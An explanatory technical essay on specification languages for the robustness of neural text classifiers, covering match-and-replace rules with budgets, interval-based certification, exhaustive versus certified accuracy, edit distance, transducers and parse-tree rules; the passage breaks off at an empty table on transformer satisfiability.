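# Languages for Specifying the Robustness of Text Classifiers

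## What a robustness property says and how it can be checked

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four topics for a news story. Rewording or misspelling the text without changing its meaning should not change the label, but it often does. A specification language for robustness is a notation for stating exactly which changed texts must keep the original label. Software can then test the classifier on those texts or try to prove that none of them changes the label.

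The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. A tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which may be words, characters or fragments of words, and the network looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that training tends to give similar words nearby vectors. But an edit that makes no difference to a human reader may still change the numbers substantially. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of text edits from IBM, describes how a doubled space can lengthen the token sequence and how a typo can break a familiar word into rare fragments.

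*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) gives an example from a collection of film-review sentences. A classifier correctly labelled "this is pretty dicey material ." as negative, but labelled it positive after "is" was changed to "becomes" and "pretty" and the full stop were each duplicated. Researchers call such an edited string an adversarial example. "Becomes" may not mean exactly the same as "is", and whether allowed strings keep their meaning is a separate problem, but none of the three edits makes the sentence more favourable to the film.

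Edits of this sort can change characters, words or whole sentences, and some are trivial. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, describe a case where extra full stops and spaces between words lowered the toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's tool for rating abusive comments. Large language models still have this problem. Tran lists twelve cases in which a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then answered it wrongly after one small edit, such as a typo or a doubled space. A separate model judged the two versions of each question to be equal in meaning. Because the cases were selected, they show that such errors happen but not how often.

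### The property

Write F for the classifier, x for a text and y for its correct label. A specification assigns to x a perturbation space S(x): the set of strings that it allows in place of x, including x itself. The classifier is robust on x if

for all z in S(x), F(z) = y.

For the fragment "to the movie", a specification might permit at most one deletion, of "to" or "the", and at most one replacement, of "movie" with "film" or "movies". There are then three options for the small words (keep both, drop "to", or drop "the") and three for the noun, so S(x) has nine members.

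The formula is a special case of a general pattern. Albarghouthi writes properties of networks as a precondition on the input, a call to the network and a postcondition on the output. Whenever an input meets the precondition, the output must meet the postcondition. For robustness, the postcondition is trivial, since the output only has to be the label y. The difficult part is writing a precondition that states which strings the property covers. Albarghouthi agrees with those who think specification is harder than verification, and text is a good example because no obvious numerical distance tracks sameness of meaning.

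Other papers use the word "robustness" for different quantities. *CluCERT* (2025) uses a radius d such that the prediction stays the same on every sentence that differs from the original in at most d tokens. A classifier that gives the same wrong answer on x and on all of those sentences meets this definition but not the formula above. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) defines robustness as the change in average test accuracy after a perturbation. An average can hide changes in individual answers. When Tran swapped easily confused words, accuracy barely changed on any model, yet around fifty answers changed on each, because the swaps made some correct answers wrong and accidentally corrected others. Such changes cannot cancel out in a property that must hold for every member of S(x).

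### What a language adds

A domain-specific language is a small notation for one kind of task. Its grammar determines which expressions are well formed, and each of these has a fixed meaning, so a tool can read an expression and act on it. Regular expressions, which text editors use for searching, are a familiar example. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) defines a language in which a specification is a list of rules, each with a budget, the maximum number of times the rule may apply to one input. The list maps each input x to S(x), the set of strings that the rules can produce from x within their budgets.

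A list of synonyms would be simpler, but it does not specify how many words may change at once or whether deletions may be combined with replacements. A script that generates variants does specify these things, but running it yields only some members of the set, and one has to read the code to find out what it can never produce. Each group also tends to write its own script, and Tran argues that small differences between these reimplementations leave the robustness figures of different studies not directly comparable.

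Researchers can reuse an explicit specification unchanged across studies, and critics can object to a particular rule in it. Software can also process its rules separately, as the training method in the 2020 paper does by treating some by search and others by computing bounds. General-purpose verifiers offer less help with such specifications. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), most of them have only a basic query language for individual queries.

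### Enumerate, search or enclose

The direct check runs F on every member of S(x). This determines whether the property holds at x, but the time it takes depends on the size of the set. For a sentence of twenty words with three synonyms each, S(x) has 4^20 members, about 1.1 trillion, if any number of words may change, and 1,771 if at most two may change. Even with a limit on the number of changes, the set can be too large to enumerate. Zhang and colleagues count at most 68,002 strings for a 56-token text with up to four deleted stop words (words like "the" and "is") and up to two synonyms. For a text of 300 characters with up to four deleted characters and one replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, they count 20,252,321,116. Checking that input at ten thousand strings a second would take more than three weeks.

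A search tests only the members of the set that seem likely to be misclassified. HotFlip, an attack that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, uses the network's gradients (how strongly its error responds to a small change in each embedding) to estimate which edits increase the error most, and keeps the best few. If the search finds a string with the wrong label, the classifier is not robust on x, and anyone can confirm this by running F on that string. If the search finds no such string, one may still exist elsewhere in the set.

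The remaining option is to enclose the set in an abstraction, a simple geometric set that contains the embeddings of all strings in S(x) and usually other points too. The checker passes the whole abstraction through the network to get an output region. If every point in that region has the correct label, the checker has a certificate, a proof that the classifier is robust on x.

The common abstraction that takes the least computation is an interval for each number. Interval bound propagation carries these intervals through a network layer by layer. In a toy example of Zhang and colleagues, embeddings have one dimension, "movie" has the value 0.1 and "film" has 0.15. If either word may stand in the first position, its value a lies in [0.1, 0.15]. If the second position also has two candidates, with values 0 and 0.2, its value b lies in [0, 0.2]. The network computes ReLU(2a − b), where ReLU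 replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

- Doubling a gives an interval of [0.2, 0.3].
- Negating b swaps the ends and gives [−0.2, 0].
- Adding the lower ends and the upper ends puts 2a − b in [0, 0.3].
- ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends, and the output lies in [0, 0.3].

The four actual strings produce 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.1, all inside the interval. If the classifier calls a review positive whenever the output is below 0.5, this one calculation certifies all four strings. For the twenty-word sentence, a single similar pass would cover the trillion strings. If a network gives each label a separate score, the lower bound for the correct label must exceed the upper bound for every other label. In Albarghouthi's example, intervals of [0.3, 0.4] for the correct label and [0.1, 0.2] for the other are enough to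 prove robustness. If the first interval is [0.15, 0.4] instead, the two overlap and the checker can't tell whether the property holds.

### Soundness and its limits

A checker is sound if it never certifies an input on which the classifier is not robust. A checker that uses intervals is sound if each operation's output interval contains every value that the operation can produce from its input interval. Albarghouthi notes that a composition of sound steps is itself sound, so a proof for a large network can proceed one operation at a time.

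A sound checker certifies only robust classifiers, but it can fail to certify some of them. Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 1, adds x to its negation, and then adds 0.5. The output is always 0.5. The interval rules put x in [0, 1] and −x in [−1, 0], so their sum lies in [−1, 1] and the output in [−0.5, 1.5]. If outputs above zero mean "positive", the classifier is robust but the checker cannot certify it. (The x − x part is again Albarghouthi's.) The bounds are too wide because intervals record the range of each value but not the relationships between values. The input intervals also cover too much. The interval [0.1, 0.15] contains 0.12, which belongs to no word, and a box around two positions includes the string with both words replaced even where the specification allows only one replacement in total.

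When a checker does not certify an input, either the input is not robust or the method is too loose to show that it is (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*). A complete checker fails to certify only where an adversarial example exists, but complete verification is NP-complete, which in practice has limited it to small networks. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee certifying even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete one would. These results concern balls around numerical inputs such as images, but they carry over informally to text, because once an abstraction has turned S(x) into a box of vectors, the checker has to solve much the same problem.

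### Three accuracies

Each way of checking yields its own score on a test set. Exhaustive accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the classifier labels every string in S(x) correctly. Attack accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a search for a harmful string, and certified accuracy is the share for which the checker found a certificate. Provided that the checker is sound and the search stays inside S(x),

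certified accuracy ≤ exhaustive accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

An input with a certificate is robust, so it counts towards exhaustive accuracy. A robust input has no harmful string for a search to find, so it also counts towards attack accuracy. Certified accuracy is guaranteed to be a lower bound on exhaustive accuracy only if the certificates are deterministic proofs. Some methods give statistical certificates, which rely on random samples and hold with a stated confidence, so the bound can fail with some small probability.

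Zhang and colleagues measured all three on short film-review sentences, with a budget of two for each rule. They used an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time, and a Bi-LSTM, which does so in both directions. ARC is their interval-based checker. When "ARC" refers to a training method, the training objective included the checker's bounds.

| Network and allowed edits | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attack (HotFlip) | Exhaustive | Certified |
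|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM; delete stop words, replace synonyms | Normal | 84.6 | 71.9 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| Same | ARC | 82.5 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Bi-LSTM; duplicate words, replace synonyms | Normal | 83.0 | 63.4 | 56.1 | 2.1 |
| Same | HotFlip | 82.8 | 76.6 | 55.5 | 0.1 |
| Same | ARC | 80.2 | 71.4 | 66.4 | 59.8 |

The normally trained LSTM is robust on 68.9% of the inputs, and the checker can prove robustness on 4.6%. The classifier is therefore robust on about two thirds of the inputs where the checker finds no proof. Training with the bounds in the objective closes most of the gap between these figures but lowers ordinary accuracy by about two points.

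The Bi-LSTM rows show that attack accuracy, at the other end of the inequality, can be misleading. Training against HotFlip gives the best of the three networks by attack accuracy but the worst by exhaustive accuracy, slightly below normal training. Presumably the network learned to withstand the particular strings that HotFlip finds, and the same attack was then used to test it.

### The design tension

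A richer language can make checking harder just by enlarging the set of strings to be checked. Zhang and colleagues took one LSTM and raised the budgets for duplicated words and for synonyms together. At a budget of one each, exhaustive accuracy was 67.3% and certified accuracy was 63.7%. At three each, the figures were 61.9% and 49.5%. The classifier was somewhat less robust at the larger budgets, and the gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy grew from 3.6 points to 12.4. At five each, the largest set held about ten billion strings, too many to enumerate, but the checker still certified 41.7% of the inputs.

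An addition may also remove structure that the checker relies on, even if it adds few strings to the set. The abstraction in the 2020 paper handles only length-preserving rules, which replace a substring with one that has the same number of symbols. Under such rules, the third interval always describes the third symbol of the text. A rule that deletes one word adds at most n strings for a sentence of n words, few enough to enumerate by hand. But after a deletion, the third position may hold what used to be the fourth word, and every later position shifts too. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to use search instead for rules of this kind.

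## A language of match-and-replace rules

In the language that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, a specification is a finite set of pairs

S = {(T1, δ1), …, (Tn, δn)}.

Each T is a rule, and each δ is a natural number that sets that rule's budget. A rule is a pair, T = (φ, f). The match predicate φ takes a substring and returns 1 if the rule may change it and 0 if not. In practice, φ is a regular expression. The replacement function f takes a matched substring and returns the set of strings that may replace it.

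The symbols in a string can be characters or whole words, depending on what the classifier reads. "Nice" is one symbol for a word-level network and four for a character-level one.

### Writing rules

With ε for the empty string, four common edits look like this:

- Delete a stop word: φ(w) = 1 if w is on a list of stop words, and f(w) = {ε}.
- Replace a word with a synonym: φ(w) = 1 if w has an entry in a thesaurus, and f(w) is the set of synonyms in that entry.
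- Swap adjacent characters: φ(ab) = 1 for any two characters a and b, and f(ab) = {ba}.
- Duplicate a word: φ(w) = 1 for every word w, and f(w) = {w w}.

The rewrites such a formula allows depend as much on its word lists as on the formula itself. Zhang and colleagues illustrate deletion with "They are at school", where "are" and "at" count as stop words. A budget of one allows the original, "They at school" and "They are school", and a budget of two adds "They school". In their experiments, however, the list held only "and", "the", "a", "to" and "of", so the rule would match nothing in this sentence and S(x) would contain only the original. Their synonym rule was also narrow. It offered one replacement per word, the closest entry in a public paraphrase database called PPDB, and only if the two words had the same part of speech.

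The language has no separate operation for insertion, so a rule inserts a symbol by matching an existing one and returning it together with the new one. One of the rules in the 2020 experiments imitates a finger hitting two keys by matching a character c and returning c followed by a character from a neighbouring key. Since this rule always puts the new character to the right of an existing one, inserting a character before the first would take a second rule.

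Rules this simple can mislead a classifier. In the experiments, a normally trained network correctly classified a news item beginning "ky. company wins grant to study peptides" as science and technology. After one swap of adjacent characters and two replacements from neighbouring keys, the text read "yk. company wins granf to st8dy peptides", and the network classified it as world news.

### Which strings a specification allows

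The appendix to the 2020 paper defines S(x) exactly. Let x = x1 … xm. A string y belongs to S(x) if there are k places in x, the i-th running from position l_i to position r_i, and a rule number j_i for each place, such that four conditions hold.

1. Valid matches: for every i, the predicate of rule j_i accepts the substring from l_i to r_i.
2. No overlap: of any two places, one ends before the other begins.
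3. Budgets: each rule number j occurs at most δ_j times among j_1, …, j_k.
4. Replacement: for every i there is a string s_i in the set that rule j_i returns for its substring, and y is x with each of the k substrings exchanged for its s_i. Everything between the places stays as it was.

Choosing k = 0 gives y = x, so the original always belongs to its own perturbation space.

Take the sentence "This house is nice" and two rules with a budget of one each. The first replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant". The second swaps two adjacent vowels. The sentence contains one match for each rule, "nice" and the "ou" in "house", and the two do not overlap. There are three options for "nice" and two for "house", which makes six strings:

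- This house is nice
- This house is enjoyable
- This house is pleasant
- This huose is nice
- This huose is enjoyable
- This huose is pleasant

"This house is plaesant" is not among them, because the vowel rule would have to match the "ea" in "pleasant". The first condition requires matches to be in x, which contains no "ea". A larger budget for the vowel rule would change nothing here, because x has only one pair of adjacent vowels.

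### Counting the strings

The set grows quickly even for short texts. "The plot of the film bored critics" has three stop words and four other words. Suppose that each of the four has three synonyms, and that a specification allows up to two deletions of stop words and up to two synonyms. The deletions can leave the stop words in

1 + 3 + 3 = 7

states: no deletion, one of three, or two of three. For the synonyms there is one way to change nothing, there are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to change one word, and there are 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 ways to change two, which makes 67. No word falls under both rules, so the choices are independent and the total is 7 × 67 = 469 strings, if all are distinct. They need not be. In a text with "the the" in it, deleting either copy gives the same string.

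Zhang and colleagues give three sizes for longer texts:

| Allowed edits and budgets | Text | Strings in S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a stop word (4), replace a word with a synonym (2) | 56 words | at most 68,002 |
| Delete a character (4), replace a character with a keyboard neighbour (2) | first 30 of 300 characters | 7,499,469 |
| Delete a character (4), replace a character with a keyboard neighbour (1) | all 300 characters | 20,252,321,116 |

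The same arithmetic gives the first figure. There are 562 ways to delete up to four of eleven stop words and 121 ways to replace up to two of fifteen words that have one synonym each, and 562 × 121 is 68,002. With three synonyms per word, the same rules and budgets would give 556,942.

Character rules produce larger sets because nearly every position matches. There are 330,791,175 ways to pick four characters out of 300, before any replacement. The third figure looks low, because the number of choices would be close to 100 billion even if each remaining character had just one neighbouring key. Spaces may have no neighbour, and different choices may give the same string, but this probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference. The paper does not explain the count, so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude.

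Sizes like these also limited the specifications used in the experiments. To compute exhaustive accuracy, Zhang and colleagues applied the character rules only to the first 30 or 35 characters of each news item, so the robustness figures for the news networks don't measure the effect of typos later in the text. For film reviews, they applied the rules to the whole text but cut each budget to one.

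### What the design choices cost

S(x) is always finite, even with an unlimited budget. The text x has finitely many substrings, and each replacement function returns a finite set. Places cannot overlap and each covers at least one symbol, so a text of m symbols allows at most m edits. Exhaustive accuracy therefore has a definite value, which a program can compute if the sets are small. However, the language cannot express open-ended edits. An author who worries about an attacker appending an arbitrary sentence must supply a finite list of sentences instead.

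The rules also act in parallel, so each rule finds its matches in the original text and never in the output of another rule. The order of the rules therefore does not matter, and each symbol of x takes part in at most one edit. A checker can then treat the effect of several edits as the sum of the effects of single edits, which makes convex-hull checking of length-preserving rules possible. Parallel application also prevents repeated synonym substitution, so a synonym of a synonym enters the set only if the thesaurus lists it for the original word.

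This restriction excludes some ordinary errors from the set. A writer might replace "nice" with "pleasant" and then mistype it, but the set does not include the result, even though each edit is permitted on its own. The duplication rule cannot turn "very good" into "very very very good" at any budget, because the second duplication would have to act on a word that the first had already used. Similarly, two swaps cannot move a letter two places. An author can repair each of these by hand, for example by adding "plaesant" to the replacements for "nice", but the budget then counts the misspelt synonym as one edit instead of two. Languages that let rules rewrite each other's output do not need such repairs, but they lose the simple structure.

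The training method in the 2020 paper departs from the parallel reading. It uses some of the rules to search for harmful strings, then builds the abstraction for the other rules around each string it finds, so those other rules act on text that has already been edited. If the search duplicates "nice" and the abstraction covers synonyms, training includes "nice pleasant", which is not in S(x) because the one original "nice" cannot undergo both edits. Training on a few extra strings may reduce accuracy somewhat, but it does not change the definition of robustness. An attack that worked this way, however, could report a harmful string that the specification does not allow.

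The last choice is to give each rule its own budget. Separate budgets let an author allow many harmless edits and few risky ones, but they cannot directly limit the total number of edits. If the author wants at most two edits in total to the film sentence above, whether deletions or synonyms, the set has 109 strings. A budget of two for each rule gives 469 strings, including some with four edits. A budget of one for each gives 52 and leaves out every string with two synonyms.

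The author can get around this in two ways. One is to merge the rules into a single rule that matches both stop words and replaceable words, returns ε for stop words and synonyms for replaceable words, and has a budget of two. The other is to keep the rules separate and check three specifications, with budgets of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Together, the three specifications cover exactly the 109 strings, so the classifier is robust on all of them if it is robust under each specification.

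A budget is also a fixed number regardless of the text's length, so replacing two words with synonyms changes a six-word sentence much more than a three-hundred-word review. A budget doesn't control where the edits go either, so two permitted typos may land in the same word. A rule that matches whole words and returns every version with a single typo would limit each word to one typo, because the edited places cannot overlap.

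### Fixed lengths and a specification for film reviews

In principle, a regular expression can match the whole text and f can return any finite set, so the 2020 language could express almost any finite perturbation space as a single rule with a budget of one. Such a rule could replace "movie" with "film" consistently throughout a review, which local rules cannot guarantee. But the checker would receive only a list of strings, with no structure to exploit.

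In the 2021 version, Zhang and colleagues require each rule to match substrings of a fixed length s and return strings of a fixed length t. Deleting a word has s = 1 and t = 0, duplicating one has s = 1 and t = 2, and swapping two neighbours has s = t = 2. The checker for recurrent networks needs these lengths to calculate how far each word of the original has moved in the edited text.

Under this restriction, a word-level rule cannot allow both "film" and "motion picture" as replacements for "movie", because one has one word and the other has two. In a character-level version of the house example, "enjoyable" and "pleasant" differ in length too. Splitting the rule in two changes the specification. If "movie" occurs twice and the original rule has a budget of one, S(x) contains five strings. Two rules with a budget of one each give seven, because both occurrences can change, one to "film"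 and the other to "motion picture". A single rule also cannot combine deletions and synonyms under a joint budget, because ε has length zero and a synonym has length one. Checking several specifications separately still works in both cases.

Within these limits the language can still describe one kind of text in some detail. For film reviews, the same authors looked through the phrases that occurred most often in the training data and wrote this specification:

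| Rule | Budget |
|---|---|
| Exchange "this is", "this 's", "it is" and "it 's" for one another | 1 |
| Exchange "the", "this" or "a" followed by "movie" or "film" for another such phrase; likewise "the" or "these" followed by "movies" or "films" | 1 |
| Delete "one of" from "one of the most …" or "one of the …est" | 1 |
| Duplicate a question mark or an exclamation mark | 1 |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 2 |

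Every phrase in the first two rows has two tokens because the rules require fixed lengths. The third rule needs context, since it can delete "one of" only if a superlative follows. A predicate that takes only the matched substring can check for the superlative if the match includes it. The rule therefore matches four tokens, such as "one of the greatest", and returns the last two.

The first four rules allow sixteen versions of "it is one of the greatest films !" before any synonyms are substituted. These versions combine four openings, the presence or absence of "one of", and one or two exclamation marks. One of them is the ungrammatical "it is the greatest films !", because the rule deletes "one of" but keeps the plural "films".

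On short film-review sentences, an LSTM with normal training had an exhaustive accuracy of 71.0% under this specification and a certified accuracy of 21.0%. Training with the checker's bounds raised exhaustive accuracy to 77.1% and certified accuracy to 74.2%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 83.9% to 82.3%. Training against the HotFlip attack gave an exhaustive accuracy of 72.9% and a certified accuracy of 34.5%.

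The 21.0% is surprisingly high next to the 4.6% for normal training under two stop-word deletions and two synonyms. The film-review specification has the same synonym rule and budget, but adds four other rules instead of one. Most sentences probably contain few of the set phrases in those four rules, so the rules often have nothing to match, whereas stop words are common. If so, the number of places where a specification's rules match is a better guide to how hard it is to check than the number of rules.

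More rules require more computation. The 2021 checker distinguishes states by how many times each rule has been applied, which makes (δ1 + 1) × … × (δn + 1) combinations. Two rules with budgets of two give nine combinations, and the film-review specification gives 48. Zhang and colleagues ran that specification on a general implementation that accepts any rules of fixed length. They also wrote special versions for deletion, duplication and synonyms, which ran faster on graphics processors.

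### Later changes in the thesis and the code

Yuhao Zhang, first author of both papers, revised the language in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software* (2024). He combines the 2021 paper's fixed lengths with the 2020 paper's four conditions, which the 2021 paper only cited, and leaves the rest of the definition unchanged. He also proposes a similar language for edits to program code, as a basis for checking language models that work on code.

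The thesis corrects an error in the 2021 implementation, which covered some cases that belong to a budget of three when the budget for duplicating words was two. For the LSTM trained with the checker's bounds, on duplications and synonyms with budgets of two, the correction raised certified accuracy from 55.4% to 58.7%, while exhaustive accuracy stayed at 64.0%. The old certificates remain valid because they cover all the required strings as well as some extra ones. But the older code also produced the 2021 results on growing budgets, so the error, rather than the size of the sets, may explain part of the widening gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy.

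The software that Zhang and colleagues published with their 2020 paper departs from the formal language in a more useful way, by letting a rule depend on context or position. A user defines a rule by writing two Python functions. The first, get_pos, takes the list of all tokens in the text and returns the start and end of each match. The second, transformer, takes the same list and one match and produces the replacements. Both functions receive the whole text, whereas φ and f in the formal definition receive only the matched substring. A user could therefore replace "bank" only in texts that mention a river, or confine typos to the first 30 characters, as the news experiments did.

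This extra freedom does not change the semantics. All rules find their matches in the original text, so a program can list the matches and their replacements before it makes any edit, however much context the rules use. But the user can no longer understand a rule by reading a pattern, because get_pos may contain any Python code.

The package also stores the specification as an ordered list, although it is defined as a set. The order does not change which strings S(x) contains, but it affects the HotFlip search. Two users who write the same rules in a different order may therefore get different attack accuracies for the same network and perturbation space.

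## Edit distance, transducers, grammars and tree rules

A match-and-replace specification lists the edits it allows. An author can also define S(x) by a distance from x, by a machine that rewrites a text while reading it, or by rules on the grammatical structure of a sentence. These formalisms differ in which sets they can describe, whether a program can always decide if a string z belongs to S(x) (membership), and whether a program can always decide if the classifier is robust on x.

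### Edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) defines a classifier as robust at an input x if the correct label has the highest score on every string within distance k of x. Whoever writes such a specification chooses only k.

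The distance has a recursive definition. If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both strings begin with the same character, the distance is the same as it would be without that character. Otherwise, it is one plus the smallest distance obtained by dropping the first character of one string, of the other, or of both. A program that stores its intermediate results needs about m × n steps for strings of m and n characters, so membership is easy to check.

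Take "house", a five-letter word without doubled letters, and an alphabet of 26 letters. The strings within distance one are:

- the word itself, which is 1 string;
- 5 × 25 = 125 replacements;
- 151 insertions, because 26 letters can go into six gaps, which makes 156, but putting a second "o" before or after the existing one gives the same string, and likewise for the other four letters;
- 5 deletions.

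The total is 282. For "hello" it would be 281, since deleting either "l" gives "helo". A text of 300 letters has just over 15,000 strings within distance one and more than a hundred million within distance two. The set of strings within a given distance is always finite, so checking the classifier on every string can in principle decide robustness.

Distance in letters is a poor guide to distance in meaning. "The film is now funny" and "The film is not funny" differ by one letter, while "film" and "movie" are five edits apart. A radius large enough to allow that synonym would let any word of up to five letters become any other such word. Measuring the distance in words doesn't help, because inserting "not" is then a single edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues think a bound on the distance describes well the changes that a classifier should withstand. That is plausible for typos, but a radius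 cannot exclude exceptions such as changing "now" to "not". The keyboard rule of the 2020 language excludes that change because "t" is not next to "w" on the keyboard.

The radius limits the total number of edits of all kinds, while the match-and-replace language has no such shared limit. The radius also allows more edits in one place. At distance three, three new characters can go into the same gap, whereas rules that match one character and return it with a new neighbour can put at most two there, one from each side.

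However, such a broad set is hard to enclose tightly. Even at distance one, any character may change to any other, so the smallest box around the embeddings covers every string of the same length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead bound how much one edit can change the scores, which lets them certify convolutional networks at distances one and two.

### Finite-state transducers

A finite-state transducer is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one text from left to right and writes another. Each transition specifies what the machine reads, what it writes and which state comes next. If several transitions fit, the machine may take any of them, so one input can have many outputs. S(x) is the set of outputs it can write while reading x.

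The earlier specification, which allows one deletion of "to" or "the" and one replacement of "movie" with "film" or "movies", needs a transducer with four states (d, s), where d counts the deletions so far and s counts the replacements. The transducer starts in (0, 0) and may finish in any state.

| State | Reads | Writes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (d, s) | any word | the same word | (d, s) |
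| (0, s) | "to" or "the" | nothing | (1, s) |
| (d, 0) | "movie" | "film" or "movies" | (d, 1) |

On "to the movie", one output ends in state (0, 0), two in (1, 0), two in (0, 1) and four in (1, 1), which gives the nine members of S(x). With rules that match a single symbol and budgets δ1, …, δn, the same construction needs one state for each combination of budget already used, or (δ1 + 1) × … × (δn + 1) states. This equals the number of combinations in the 2021 checker.

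Longer matches need more states, because the machine must store what it has read but not yet written. To swap two adjacent letters, it reads the first without writing anything, reads the second, and then writes both in reverse order. With 26 letters and a budget of two swaps, it needs three states to count swaps and 2 × 26 states to hold the first letter of a swap, for a total of 55.

Transducers remove several restrictions of the match-and-replace language. A transducer needs three states to allow at most two edits in total, whether deletions or synonym replacements, and nine to give each kind a separate budget of two. It can limit each word to one typo by resetting its state at every space. Its output length is not fixed, so it can replace a single word with "film" or with "motion picture". An author can also feed the output of one transducer into another, and a single transducer with at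 most the product of their state counts can do the work of both. If the first replaces synonyms and the second adds typos, "nice" can become "pleasant" and then "plaesant", and each edit counts against its own budget.

Membership is still easy to decide. A program searches the combinations of a state, a position in x and a position in z. To test whether "the film" is a permitted version of "to the movie", it visits at most 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations.

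Finite-state machines cannot compute some replacement functions. For example, if the symbols are characters, no such machine can duplicate a word of any length, because it would have to store the whole word to write the second copy, and a fixed number of states cannot store words of unlimited length. Even for arbitrary words of up to ten letters, storing every possible beginning takes about 147 trillion states. Restricting the rule to dictionary words makes the task manageable because they have far fewer distinct beginnings. If each symbol is a whole word, duplication needs no memory. Reversing a passage of any length, or moving it past another, is impossible for the same reason as duplicating it. This limit applies to a single machine that must work for every x. For one given x, any finite S(x) has a finite automaton (a machine that only reads and accepts or rejects) that recognises exactly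 its members.

A transducer can also describe an infinite set of strings. If a transition reads nothing, writes "very" and returns to the same state, "very good" can gain any number of extra copies of "very". Similar loops could append an arbitrary sentence. It is still possible to decide whether a given string belongs to the set, but not to decide robustness by checking every string in it.

### Grammars and rules on parse trees

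A context-free grammar generates sentences from named parts. One rule may define a sentence as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and another may allow a noun phrase to contain a clause. Because phrases can contain phrases of their own kind, a grammar can require a verb for each subject in "the film that the critic whom the editor hired praised", however deep the nesting. A finite-state machine can do this only up to a fixed depth.

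Standard parsing algorithms take time proportional to the cube of a text's length to decide whether a context-free grammar generates it. But no program can decide in every case whether two context-free grammars have a sentence in common. So if an author writes one grammar for texts that must be positive and another for texts that must be negative, there is no general way to check that the two requirements never conflict.

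Rules can also act on a parse tree, which groups the words of a sentence into phrases. Zhang and colleagues define three such rules for Tree-LSTMs, recurrent networks that combine words in the order given by the tree. The words are at the leaves, and every other node has two children. In the tree [to [the movie]], the rules work as follows:

- Deleting "the" removes its leaf, and the sibling "movie" takes the place of their parent, which gives [to movie].
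- Duplicating "to" turns its leaf into a node with two copies below it, which gives [[to to] [the movie]].
- Substituting "film" for "movie" changes one leaf and leaves the shape alone.

Deletions can remove a whole phrase if it consists only of stop words and the budget is large enough. Budgets have the same meaning as for strings, but a checker for strings can count edits from left to right, whereas a checker for trees has to consider how the edits divide between the two children of each node. There are three ways to divide two deletions, and nine ways to divide two deletions plus two substitutions.

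These three rules produce the same word sequences as their string versions, but they also give each edited sentence a tree, which the network needs as input. The certificate therefore covers only those trees. If a deployed system runs a parser on each incoming sentence, the parser may group "to to the movie" differently from [[to to] [the movie]], and the certificate wouldn't cover the resulting tree.

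Other tree rules could produce sentences that local string rules cannot. A rule for the passive voice would match a sentence made of a subject A, a verb and an object B, and return B, a form of "be", the participle of the verb, "by" and A. It would turn "The critics praised the film" into "The film was praised by the critics". The rule moves whole subtrees, so A and B may be of any length, and a finite-state transducer could not do the same. The rule also needs a table of participles, and it must make "was" or "were" agree with the new subject and turn "they" into "them". As with strings, a finite budget keeps the set finite, so membership and robustness remain decidable.

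But such a rule depends on a correct parse. In "The critic praised the film with enthusiasm", a parser may attach "with enthusiasm" to "the film". The rule would then produce "The film with enthusiasm was praised by the critic" and miss the intended "The film was praised with enthusiasm by the critic". In "The film lasted two hours", a parser that labels "two hours" as an object would lead the rule to produce "Two hours were lasted by the film". A sound checker's guarantee would still hold for the set of sentences it received, but that would be the wrong set. Word-level rules that depend on a part-of-speech tagger have a milder form of this problem.

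### Repeated rewriting

The rules of the 2020 language all act on the original text. In a semi-Thue system, by contrast, rules can act on each other's output any number of times. Such a system is a finite list of rules, each replacing one fixed substring with another. Whether it can turn x into z is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case.

This is because the rules can imitate any computer program. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape of symbols, a current state and a reading position. A string can record all three, with a marker for the state placed just before the symbol being read. The instruction "in state p, on reading 0, write 1, move right and enter state q" becomes a rule that replaces "p0" with "1q". Other rules handle moves to the left and the ends of the tape. A string with the marker for halting is reachable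 from the starting string exactly when the machine halts, and no program can decide in general whether a machine halts.

Robustness is then undecidable even for a classifier whose label depends only on whether the text contains the halting marker, because this classifier is robust on the starting string exactly when the machine never halts.

Undecidability requires both unlimited steps and rules that can lengthen the text, so restricting either one avoids it. Limiting the number of steps makes the set of reachable strings finite, so edit distance avoids the problem even though its edits can build on each other. Rules that never lengthen the text also keep the set finite, although it may be exponentially large. If every rule replaces one word with one other word, a program can follow the chains of synonyms for each word separately.

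### Infinite sets and neural networks

Robustness can be undecidable even for a simple infinite set, because the classifier itself may be hard to analyze. If S(x) contains every string, a two-label classifier is robust on x exactly when it gives no string the wrong label. Theorists study this as the emptiness or satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether a given network accepts any text.

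Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked this about transformer encoders. In a transformer, each layer updates the vector at every position using a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, an operation called attention. The weights come from scores. Softmax, the usual choice in practice, gives every position some weight, while hardmax divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. The answers depend on the arithmetic and on the length of the text:

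| Encoder | Length of text | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
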